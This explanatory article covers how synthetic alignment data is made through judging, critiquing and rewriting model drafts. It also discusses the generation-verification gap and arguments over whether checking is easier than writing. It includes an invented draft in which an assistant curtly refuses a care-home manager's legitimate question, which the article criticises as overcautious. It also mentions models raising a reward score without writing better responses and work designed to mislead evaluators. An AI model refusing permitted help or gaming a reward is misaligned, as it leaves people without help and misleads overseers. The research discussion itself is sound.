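# When critiquing and rewriting responses makes better synthetic alignment data

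## How is synthetic alignment data made, and where do critique and rewriting come in?

Alignment data is used to train a language model's behavior rather than its knowledge. Most of it consists of example conversations in which an assistant behaves well, or pairs of responses with the better one marked. Behaving well is usually summarized as being helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced these three criteria, partly because they are easy to remember, and acknowledged that they conflict. For example, a response cannot both help a user hurt someone and be harmless to the victim. Milder conflicts are common, and much alignment data is meant to show a model how to handle them.

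People used to write and label most of this material, but language models now do a large share of the work. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of an online course on training language models, defines the resulting synthetic data broadly as any training data that another AI model generated at least in part. Cost is one reason for the change. Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which response is better costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. He thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human data for example responses, though the leading developers still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. He also gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but carry biases that end up in the data.

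Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its Claude models make many kinds of training data for later versions, including responses and rankings of possible responses. The standard for both is a constitution, a written set of principles that a model is given when it judges or rewrites responses.

### What training does with the data

Supervised fine-tuning is the simpler use. The developer takes a model that already predicts text well and trains it further on example responses, adjusting its parameters to make each token (a word or a piece of one) more probable given the text before it. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their faults, because nothing in them marks which sentences are good and which are bad. The quality of each response therefore matters a great deal.

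Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, with one marked as better. Developers use pairs for questions with no right answer, such as which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder (both examples are from the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*). There are two main ways to learn from pairs. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the older one, which has three steps. The developer trains a model to follow instructions, then trains a reward model on preference pairs to give any response a single score, and then optimises the first model to write responses that score highly. The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) explains that without this penalty, the model may find ways to raise the score that have little to do with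 writing better responses.

The newer way, direct preference optimisation or DPO, skips the reward model. For a prompt x and a response y, define

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant that sets the scale. Training minimises −log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) ), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when r(x, winner) increases relative to r(x, loser).

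*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that because only the difference between the two responses counts, a preference pair doesn't show whether the winner was any good. If the winners in a dataset deserve 8 out of 10 and the losers 6, a model that already writes responses worth 9 may get worse by learning to prefer the 8s.

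### One prompt through the pipeline

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic researchers built a small dataset of "difficult advice", about 3 million tokens in all. In each example, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or dodging oversight asks an AI assistant what to do, so the assistant only advises on a dilemma that the user faces.

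A model writes the prompts in several steps. It reads the constitution and a short description of the behaviour that worries the developers, then lists principles relevant to that behaviour. For each principle it invents types of situation, and for each type some concrete scenarios. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted this recipe with Claude Opus 5 in every role, using 40 principles, 10 types of situation per principle and 10 scenarios per type, for a total of 4,000 scenarios. The model then turns each scenario into a user's message, samples a trial response, and uses that response to rewrite the message. The rewrite is meant to correct models' tendency to write users who introduce themselves by name and explain far more than a real person would.

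An invented example illustrates the rest. The deputy manager of a care home writes, the night before an inspection, that nobody logged the medicine fridge's temperature for eleven days. The manager is sure the fridge ran normally, but fears that a bad report could close the home and separate its residents. The manager asks whether it would be so wrong to fill in the missing readings.

Next, a model writes a draft, the response before any judging or rewriting. Kutasov and colleagues generate theirs with part of the constitution in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Even so, a draft might look like this.

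Invented draft:

> I can't help with falsifying records, which is illegal and could put residents at risk. I recommend asking your compliance officer or a lawyer how to proceed.

Next, a judge model scores a response or picks the better of several. A judge asked only whether the assistant helped to fake the log would pass this draft, but one told to apply the whole constitution would probably fail it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They also worry that a model that learns to recommend professional help by rote may generalise to caring more about covering itself than about the person asking. Training a model on enough drafts like this one could have the same effect.

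The developer can then keep the draft, discard it, or repair it. A kept draft goes into the training set unchanged. Developers call it filtering when they discard the drafts the judge rejects and train on the rest. This wastes the computation used to write the rejected drafts, and may also lose a prompt if no other draft is available for it. Repair can begin with a critique, a written statement of what is wrong with the draft.

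Invented critique:

> The draft correctly advises against inventing readings, but it gives the manager no help for tomorrow morning and treats an honest worry as attempted fraud. Referring the manager to a lawyer protects the adviser more than the residents. A better response would explain why a made-up reading is worse than a gap and what the manager can still do tonight.

Invented rewrite:

> I'd leave the gap. A made-up reading could hide spoiled insulin, and if it were discovered, the inspector would have reason to doubt every honest entry in the book. Tonight, you could write a dated note of which days are missing and why, download anything the fridge's sensor stored, ask the pharmacist whether any stock needs replacing, and show the inspector the note before she finds the gap.

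This is a critique-guided rewrite because the rewriter had both the draft and the critique. A direct rewrite leaves out the critique. The published recipes of Kutasov and colleagues and of Lowet and Kurzeja seem to use direct rewrites. In both, a fresh copy of the model reads the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, then rewrites the response. Neither recipe lists a written critique as a separate output. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, did include one.

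Kutasov and colleagues printed one finished conversation, chosen at random. In it, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be free to cut 20% or 25% of network capacity without human approval, instead of the present 10%. In the final response, the assistant doesn't name a number, but it gives advice rather than refusing. It asks why an earlier automated cut blacked out 47,000 customers, suggests automatic action only for steps that are easy to reverse, and asks whether the approval process could be faster.

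Before training there is usually another round of judging. Lowet and Kurzeja had the model score each finished conversation from 0 to 10 for agreement with the constitution and for realism, and kept those that scored at least 9 for agreement and 8 for realism. They also dropped refusals, so the care-home draft would probably have been dropped even with a high score. Of the 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 became training records. Little of that loss seems to reflect bad advice. The largest causes were refusals to write the prompt (about 10%), filters against naming real AI products, and caps on stock phrases. Before the caps, a third of the system prompts opened with the same two-word label.

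### Four things a model can do with a draft

The walk-through ran together several operations that yield different training data.

A model can score a draft, for example with a grade out of ten or the probability it gives to the word "correct". The simplest way to use these scores is to sample many responses, keep those that reach a threshold, and fine-tune on them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this method under the name rejection sampling. In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N drafts for one prompt and keeps only the highest-scoring one. Both methods produce examples for supervised fine-tuning. The score can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model has no example to imitate.

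A model can compare two drafts to produce a preference pair, which is then used to train a reward model or in a round of DPO. This is convenient because the judge doesn't need an absolute standard, but it also means that both drafts can be bad. If both refused the care-home manager, the judge would still prefer the less curt refusal, and the pair would look like any other in the dataset.

Critiquing a draft produces text about a response rather than an answer a user would want. The critique can guide a rewrite, serve as an example for training a model to write critiques, or improve a judge. Song mentions one system, Critic-RM, in which critiques help a reward model predict better scores.

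Rewriting yields the most because the new version can serve both as an example for supervised fine-tuning and as the winner in a preference pair with the draft. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built 32,000 such pairs. The small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the drafts, and the stronger GPT-4-turbo revised each one, changing as little as it could. In one of their examples, the draft miscounts the Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects the number to three but keeps the outline of the answer.

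The reason to change little is that two independent drafts differ in dozens of ways unrelated to quality, and the preference label doesn't identify which difference led to the preference. As a rough check, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the share of tokens in a pair that appear in both responses. It was 43% for a draft and its revision, 39% for two drafts from the same model with a judge choosing between them, and 24% when the stronger model wrote the preferred response from scratch. Revision therefore has a modest edge over the ordinary two-draft method. The rewriter was also a much better model than the drafter, an advantage that a frontier developer with no stronger model to use does not have.

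### Where the computation goes

The stages all draw on the same budget. In Lowet and Kurzeja's recipe, each piece of advice takes about six model calls: write the prompt, sample a trial response, rewrite the prompt, draft the real response, rewrite it, and score it. Half the scenarios produced no record that was kept, so each kept record took roughly eleven or twelve calls, not counting the calls used to invent the scenarios. The calls also differ in cost, because a judge reads a long conversation and may write only a few numbers, while a rewriter has to write the whole response again.

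Suppose a developer can make eight model calls for the care-home prompt. They could generate seven drafts and use one judgement to pick the best. They could generate two drafts and use six judgements to choose between them, which would average out the judge's random errors but not any consistent bias. Or they could generate one draft, put it through three rounds of critique and rewriting, and use the last call for a final check.

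Which is best depends on the model. Extra drafts help only if they differ from one another and the judge can tell good from bad. Song and colleagues note that if a model always gave its single most likely response, a judge would have nothing to select. The generation-verification gap measures the judge's ability by how much the average quality of a model's responses rises when they are selected or reweighted using the judge's scores. Selection can return nothing better than the best draft, so if all seven drafts refuse the manager, the selected one does too.

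Rewriting could in principle get past that ceiling. But a rewriter can also make a good draft worse, and a model that failed to write a good response on its first attempt may not manage it on its second, with or without a critique.

Deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between drafting, judging and rewriting requires comparing methods that use the same total amount. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Kutasov and colleagues call the final rewrite the most important step in their pipeline, and the trained model behaved worse when they removed it. But the version with the rewrite also used an extra model call for every response. Their experiment doesn't show whether using that call to write a second draft, and having a strict judge choose between the two, would have helped as much.

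## What is the generation-verification gap, and how is it measured?

The generation-verification gap is the quality that a judge's scores add. Song and colleagues defined it precisely in December 2024 and presented the definition in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Instead of the loose idea that judging is easier than writing, their definition gives a number that can differ for every combination of drafter, judge and task.

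Let u(x, y) be the true quality of response y to prompt x. Let J(f) be the average of u over the prompts in a task and the responses that model f writes to them. A judge g scores each response, and a weight function w turns the score into a weight. For filtering, the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Reweighting gives each response a new probability,

f_g(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(g's score for y)

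and the gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

The judge's scores affect only the weights, while J uses true quality, so a judge that gives every response ten out of ten has a gap of zero. If the drafter and the judge are the same model, the gap measures how far that model can improve its own data without outside help. The gap concerns only scores, so researchers use a separate generator-discriminator-critique comparison to test whether a model can also describe the faults it detects.

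A model that already answers 99% of questions correctly has at most one point to gain, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap as well, which divides by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = average over prompts of [ (quality after − quality before) / (best possible quality − quality before) ]

### A hundred drafts

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts in reply to the care-home manager, and 60 of them are good. The judge accepts 90% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones, so it keeps 66 drafts, 54 good and 12 bad, and discards the other 34. The share of good drafts rises from 60% to 82%, a gap of 22 points. The largest possible gain was 40 points, so the relative gap is 22/40, or 0.55.

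The gap shrinks quickly as the judge gets closer to chance:

| Good drafts accepted | Bad drafts accepted | Drafts kept | Quality of kept drafts | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 66 | 82% | 22 points | 0.55 |
| 80% | 40% | 64 | 75% | 15 points | 0.38 |
| 70% | 50% | 62 | 68% | 8 points | 0.19 |
| 60% | 60% | 60 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 70% | 58 | 52% | −8 points | −0.21 |

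In general, if a share p of the drafts is good and the judge accepts a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones,

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The gap is zero if a equals b, and also if the drafts are all good or all bad, since a filter then has nothing to separate.

It matters that all 100 drafts answer the same prompt. Suppose the model instead wrote one draft for each of 100 prompts, 60 easy ones that it always answers well and 40 hard ones that it always answers badly. The same judge would keep the same 66 drafts, and 82% of them would be good, but no prompt would have a better response than before. The filter would mostly have removed hard prompts. Song and colleagues' definition gives a gap of zero in this case because it reweights responses within each prompt. A developer who filters a dataset with one response per prompt, as Lowet and Kurzeja did, gets only this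 weaker improvement from the filter.

Best-of-N selection behaves similarly. In a simulation, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds that the gain from picking the top-scoring draft is proportional to the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 drafts, selection achieved 50.2% of the gain possible with a perfect judge.

Some researchers use the same name for almost the opposite quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap as the share of prompts with at least one correct draft minus the share for which the judge picks a correct one. Suppose there are 100 prompts with several drafts each, and a single draft is correct 60% of the time. At least one draft is correct for 95 prompts, and the judge picks a correct one for 75. Song and colleagues' gap is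 then 15 points (75 − 60), the improvement from using the judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' gap is 20 points (95 − 75), the further improvement possible with a perfect judge, which is why they want to shrink it.

### Measurements on base models

Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, released in 2023 and 2024. They used base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. An assistant model may already have trained on data it judged itself, which would make the results harder to interpret. The patterns were noisier in the assistant versions they tested.

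For each prompt, the model wrote 128 drafts and judged each one once. Most of the work used maths problems with known answers: 1,320 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test and 5,000 harder ones from the MATH test. The researchers compared several kinds of judging prompt. One asked whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability of the word "Correct" as the score. Others asked for a justification of up to 50 words, followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. The researchers also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared drafts in pairs.

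Most of the gaps on GSM8K were between 1 and 8 points, far smaller than the 22 points in the example above. Qwen-1.5 7B, which answered 53% of the questions correctly, gained 7.4 points with the one-word judgement and 4.1 with a justified verdict. But the one-word method was erratic. With the same threshold, the 14B model in the same family lost 5.6 points, though it still gained 1.8 with justified verdicts. Keeping only drafts that passed several kinds of judgement often helped a little more.

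Song and colleagues conclude that small models can't improve themselves this way, because their gaps are zero or negative under nearly every judging method. Their detailed results clearly support this only for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model. Llama-2 7B gained about 2 points under some one-word settings, and Qwen-2 0.5B gained up to 4.6. But with justified judgements, all three small models gained less than one point.

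The relative gap grew with model size, but the absolute gap had no such trend. When the judge justified a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap in the Qwen-2 family rose from 1.6% for the 0.5B model to 14.3% for the 72B model. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the base model.

Some of this rise could be an artefact, because the relative gap grows as drafts get better even if the judge's error rates stay fixed. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones has a relative gap of 0.17 when 10% of the drafts are good, and 0.64 when 90% are. Larger models write correct drafts more often, so their relative gap could rise without any improvement in judging.

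A separate experiment that paired different drafters and judges from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families is therefore better evidence. The gap grew as the judge got larger when the drafter was held fixed, so larger models do seem to be better judges. It shrank as the drafter got larger when the judge was held fixed, presumably because stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. The gap was not always positive when a small model judged a large one.

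Some tasks had almost no gap. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 models from 0.5B to 72B all gained less than one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. More surprisingly, most models gained nothing on four-by-four sudoku, even though a completed grid is easy to check. The exception was Qwen-2 72B, which nearly tripled its accuracy, from 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that base models' training data contains many examples of checking maths but few of checking sudoku.

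The trivia result needs some revision. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it, so a gap opened and then usually closed as training continued. Frontier models show a similar gap for facts with moderate coverage online. Asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. However, Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves, and a model's own wrong answers may be harder for it to reject. They did not test whether filtering a model's own answers would exploit the gap.

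### From better data to a better model

A positive gap means that the data has improved. For the model to improve as well, Song and colleagues list three conditions: the drafts must vary in quality, the judge must be informative enough to produce a gap, and training must reproduce the reweighted responses faithfully. If training falls short of the quality of the reweighted data by at most ε, then

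improvement in the model ≥ gap − ε

The loss can come from ordinary limits of training, such as too few examples or too little training on them. The trained model can also do better than its data for reasons that have little to do with judging. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-1.5 7B and 14B gained more from one round of training than the gap predicted, because they had learned to state their final answers in the format the marking software required. The software then credited answers it had previously missed. Anyone who measured only the trained models would have mistaken this extra gain for better self-judgement.

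The gap also shrinks as a model is repeatedly trained on its own judgements. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of drafting, judging and training with Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in larger models than in smaller ones. With one-word judgements, the 7B model's gap almost vanished after one round on GSM8K and after about four on MATH. A developer can't expect to turn a small gap into a large gain by repeating the process, at least not with the same prompts and no new information.

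Meanwhile the drafts became less diverse. Song and colleagues tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k drafts is correct. Over successive rounds, it rose for small k and fell for large k. The model was more likely to be right on any one attempt, but it could no longer solve some questions it had occasionally answered correctly before.

Diversity no longer fell when the answer key replaced the self-judge. It still fell with Qwen-1.5 72B, a stronger but imperfect judge. This suggests that the damage comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts. Training makes those answers more common, and they crowd out rarer correct ones. In alignment data, the equivalent might be a plausible but mediocre style of advice that the judge always accepts.

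### Measurements on newer models

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, repeated the exercise on nine tasks with 37 models, including assistant models trained to reason at length before answering. They measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. For the hundred drafts, this is again 82% − 60%, or 22 points. To check that verifier gain predicts something useful, they had 12 models resample answers until a judge accepted one, for every pairing of drafter and judge. The prediction became more accurate as they raised the limit on attempts from three to ten.

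Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from using judges from a different family. Self-judging hardly helped the strongest reasoning families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their small gains appear to contradict the finding that the relative gap grows with compute, but Lu and colleagues found larger self-judging gains in the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while drafting, which leaves little for a separate judgement to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of the older families' solutions.

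That count is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Lu and colleagues also found another likely cause: judges accepted wrong solutions more often the more the drafter's solutions resembled their own. Reasoning training made Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong solutions, but much better at judging solutions from other model families.

A strong drafter's errors are hard for other models to catch too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 assistant models judge one another's answers. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. In the hundred-draft example, a judge that accepts 95% of good drafts would have a gap of about 22 points if it rejected 68% of the bad drafts, and about 3 points if it rejected 17%.

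Zhou and colleagues found that filtering helped weak-to-medium drafters most. On one set of fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. With strong drafters, GPT-4o was little better as a judge than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved the results much.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar pattern for frontier models on difficult maths. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding its own errors. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) finds that training a model to produce correct solutions brings no matching improvement in its ability to judge them.

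A developer whose best model both drafts and judges should therefore expect less from selection than the 2024 measurements suggest, at least on problems of this kind. It is uncertain how far this applies to advice, because a model may check its arithmetic while drafting but not whether it is being kind or candid.

### When there is no answer key

Nearly all of these measurements depend on knowing the right answer. Nobody has an answer key for the care-home manager's question, or for most alignment data, so u(x, y) usually comes from a stronger model. The gap then measures how far the judge's choices agree with that model's, rather than quality. If both models overrate long lists of precautions, filtering will select for long lists and the measured gap will be positive, though the manager is no better off.

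Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, measured the gap for short stories. A Qwen3 model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. GPT-5.2 chose these picks over single drafts more than half the time, even when the model had only two stories to compare. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model than for the 4B one. This is decent evidence that a gap exists outside maths, though it relies on GPT-5.2's judgments as a proxy for literary merit.

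Human ratings from their training experiments offer some support. The 4B model trained on its own pairwise judgements, with a new criterion added every 100 steps. Three professional annotators then preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. Training with a fixed checklist worked less well. The training reward climbed steadily, but GPT-5.2's preference for the trained model's stories did not rise consistently. The judge's own scores therefore can't serve as the measure of quality.

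The stronger model's verdicts may also be unstable. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models on writing and on judging, with GPT-4o as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on one set of prompts and 0.84 on another. But the researchers had first discarded 51% and 58% of the comparisons, respectively, because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places. They suspect that many of these pairs were too similar for a clear preference. Drafts from a single model are often similar too, so a developer choosing among them may get many unstable verdicts.

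*Do Before You Judge* (2025) finds that, under standard methods, how well a model answers correlates only weakly with how well it judges. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't establish a gap, since the model that answers best could also judge best and still gain nothing by judging its own drafts.

Other substitutes for an answer key also have faults. A developer could check that a judge gives the same score each time, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) points out that this measures stability, and that only comparing the scores with human ratings shows whether the judge agrees with people. A model could write the key, but *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that model-written lists of acceptable answers leave out correct ones, so some good drafts would be marked as bad.

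The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of drafts without seeing the judge's scores, then calculate the gap as in the hundred-draft example. Even if the labellers made no mistakes, a gap of 22 points measured from a hundred labels would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. A hundred labels would also be too few to reliably distinguish a gap of 3 points from no gap, and many of the gaps researchers have measured on maths are about that size.

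## Why would judging a response be easier than writing a good one?

The best-known argument comes from the theory of computation. Solving a hard sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of such problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve.

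Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argued that judging work is easier than producing it in areas far outside mathematics too. Leike was defending OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluate it, which makes sense only if evaluating is easier. Leike's examples include sport, where spectators can see who is winning, and smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build. Another is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees reviewing the same paper agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because committees reject most papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree about 63% of the time.

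Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers can't tell what a nutritional supplement contains without lab equipment. Evaluation may also get much harder when someone has designed the work to mislead, or when the evaluator can't safely run code to see what it does.

### Wentworth's objection

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against generalizing from NP to all problems. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the complexity argument shows that checking is easier than solving only for those problems.

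In Wentworth's counterexample, generating an answer is trivial but checking one is impossible in general. The task is to write a computer program that eventually stops rather than running forever. Anyone can do this, for example by writing a program that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

One commenter under the post objected that the example compares an easy case of generating with the hardest cases of checking, and offered the simpler example of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile. It's hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but a customer can just ask for a taller one. Another commenter thought that whoever writes the program should also supply a proof that it halts, and that the checker should send back any program whose proof is too hard to follow. A third argued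 that, formally, checking can't be harder than solving if the checker may use any valid method, because the checker can ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem.

The first two replies apply fairly well to training data, since a developer can discard any draft that is hard to judge. But a filter that dropped all advice with uncertain consequences would leave a dataset of safe, generic advice. The third reply helps less, because a judge that wrote its own advice for the care-home manager would still have to decide whose advice was better.

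One commenter in the thread argued that checking work becomes hard when its author may be trying to fool the checker, who then has to guard against every possible trick. The commenter thought reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers needn't catch every error. The reply was that nobody could write papers to that standard either, and that a security flaw may be very hard to find in a program but is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

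That last point is a reason to want written critiques as well as scores, since a specific criticism is easier to check than a whole draft. But another commenter pointed out that finding and fixing one problem after another never establishes that none are left.

Wentworth returned to the dispute in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which is about Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback. Wentworth suspects that Christiano's slogan, "verification is easier than generation", rests on a stronger belief that verification is generally easy. Wentworth rejects that belief and expects most goods in an ordinary house to have flaws that the buyer would have paid to avoid but didn't know to look for. A commenter replied that Christiano and others claim only that, in many important conditions, evaluating something is easier than making something equally complex.

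Judging can be easier than creating and still be hard. If a proof took ten years to find and takes a month to check, checking it is far easier than finding it, but someone with only an afternoon to check it would learn little. Wentworth could likewise be right that the fridge is hard to judge, even though building a better one would be harder.

Neither claim is quite what a developer needs. A filter can improve the data even where checking is hard, as long as the judge does somewhat better than chance. And a task that a computer program can check easily may still be hard for a language model to check, as with the base models that gained nothing from checking their own sudoku grids.

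### Sharpening what the model can already write

If one model both drafts and judges, it isn't obvious where any improvement could come from. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that a model can't create new information by training on its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) accept this in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and argue that the benefit is computational, because the model can already produce good responses but doesn't reliably do so when it writes in its ordinary way.

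They define sharpening as shifting a model's probability towards the responses that it scores highest. Their mathematics uses about the simplest score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a response. This is easy to calculate for a given response by adding the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. But finding the response with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Picking the most likely token at each step can miss it, because a likely opening may lead to many different endings, each unlikely.

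In a much simplified version of the care-home example, the model opens with "I can't" 60% of the time and "I'd leave" 40% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow "I can't", so each complete refusal has a probability of 6%. After "I'd leave", one ending has a probability of 90% and gives the manager good advice, so that complete response has a probability of 36%. A model that always picks the most likely opening will refuse, even though the good advice is six times as likely as any single refusal.

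One way to sharpen a model is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model. With the log-probability as the score, the ideal result is

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

If β = 1, this squares every probability and then rescales them so they add up to 100%. The table shows the effect on the example, and what would happen if the ten refusals were one stock sentence with a probability of 60%.

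| Response | Before | After, with ten different refusals | After, with one stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 36% | 77.5% | 26.4% |
| Refusals, in total | 60% | 21.5% | 73.3% |
| Anything else | 4% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Sharpening favours the good advice only if the refusals vary. If the model repeats a stock refusal, sharpening makes it worse. A developer would normally ask the model to grade its drafts rather than rely on their probability, and Huang and colleagues count such grades as another kind of score. But sharpening only makes high-scoring responses more common, so developers have to test on each task whether those responses are also good.

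On reasoning tasks with known answers, scoring responses by their probability often works. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt from seven models on six tasks and kept the most probable one, which often beat picking the most likely token at each step. On the MATH problems, correct solutions from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved the models they tried it on, so the benefit of drawing 50 responses can carry over to a model that writes only one.

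The method also needs the original model to give good responses enough probability that some turn up among the drafts, a condition Huang and colleagues call coverage. If one draft in a thousand is good, 50 drafts will include a good one only about 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected drafts works when coverage is sufficient, and that reinforcement learning can in principle work without it by deliberately exploring unusual responses. Sharpening is also consistent with the loss of diversity that Song and colleagues measured over repeated rounds of self-training.

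### Learning to judge without learning to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model can learn to recognise good responses without first learning to write them, even for a judge that uses only a language model's own probabilities.

Their judge scores a response by the quantity r(x, y) from direct preference optimisation, which is β times the logarithm of how many times likelier the response has become since training began. Suppose that the judge scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, and so never ranks a pair wrongly. The theorem states that this is possible even if

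probability of a correct response after training ≤ e^(δ/β) × probability before training

The factor e^(δ/β) doesn't depend on the prompt. If δ/β is 3, the factor is about 20. A model that initially wrote a correct response once in a billion attempts could then become a perfect judge while still writing a correct response only once in 50 million attempts. This is possible because the score compares each response's probability with its initial probability, so a correct response can score well and still be extremely unlikely.

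Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route only requires following it, but no fast general method for finding a valid one is known, and just ten points can be listed in over 3.6 million orders. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new graphs, the trained model ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. When asked to write routes, it produced no valid ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

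This is good evidence that judging and writing can be separate abilities, but it doesn't show that a model can become a good judge unaided, because the researchers supplied labels marking which routes were valid. A developer with no answer key for advice has no such labels.

Judges of this type also have a weakness that matters for rewriting. Razin and colleagues found that they depend heavily on a response's exact wording. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, these judges were usually less accurate than ordinary reward models, which compute a score from the model's internal representation of the text. When the subject changed to maths or code, the judges did as well as the reward models or better.

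### Four advantages a judge can have

A positive gap doesn't by itself show that judging is easier than writing, because the judge may have had more information, used more computation, or been a stronger model than the drafter.

Extra information can make a response much easier to judge. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Checking a competition maths answer is trivial with the answer key, and a good set of tests saves people from tediously reading code. Without such help, checking can take as long as solving. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where the natural way to check the sum is to redo the addition.

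| The judge's advantage | Can a model supply it for itself? | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Judging is easier in itself | Yes, on tasks where this is true | This is what remains after ruling out the other three |
| Extra information, such as a constitution, a reference answer or a tool | No, someone must provide it | Give the drafter the same information |
| More computation | Yes, at a price | Let the drafter use as much |
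| A stronger model | No | Use one model for both jobs |

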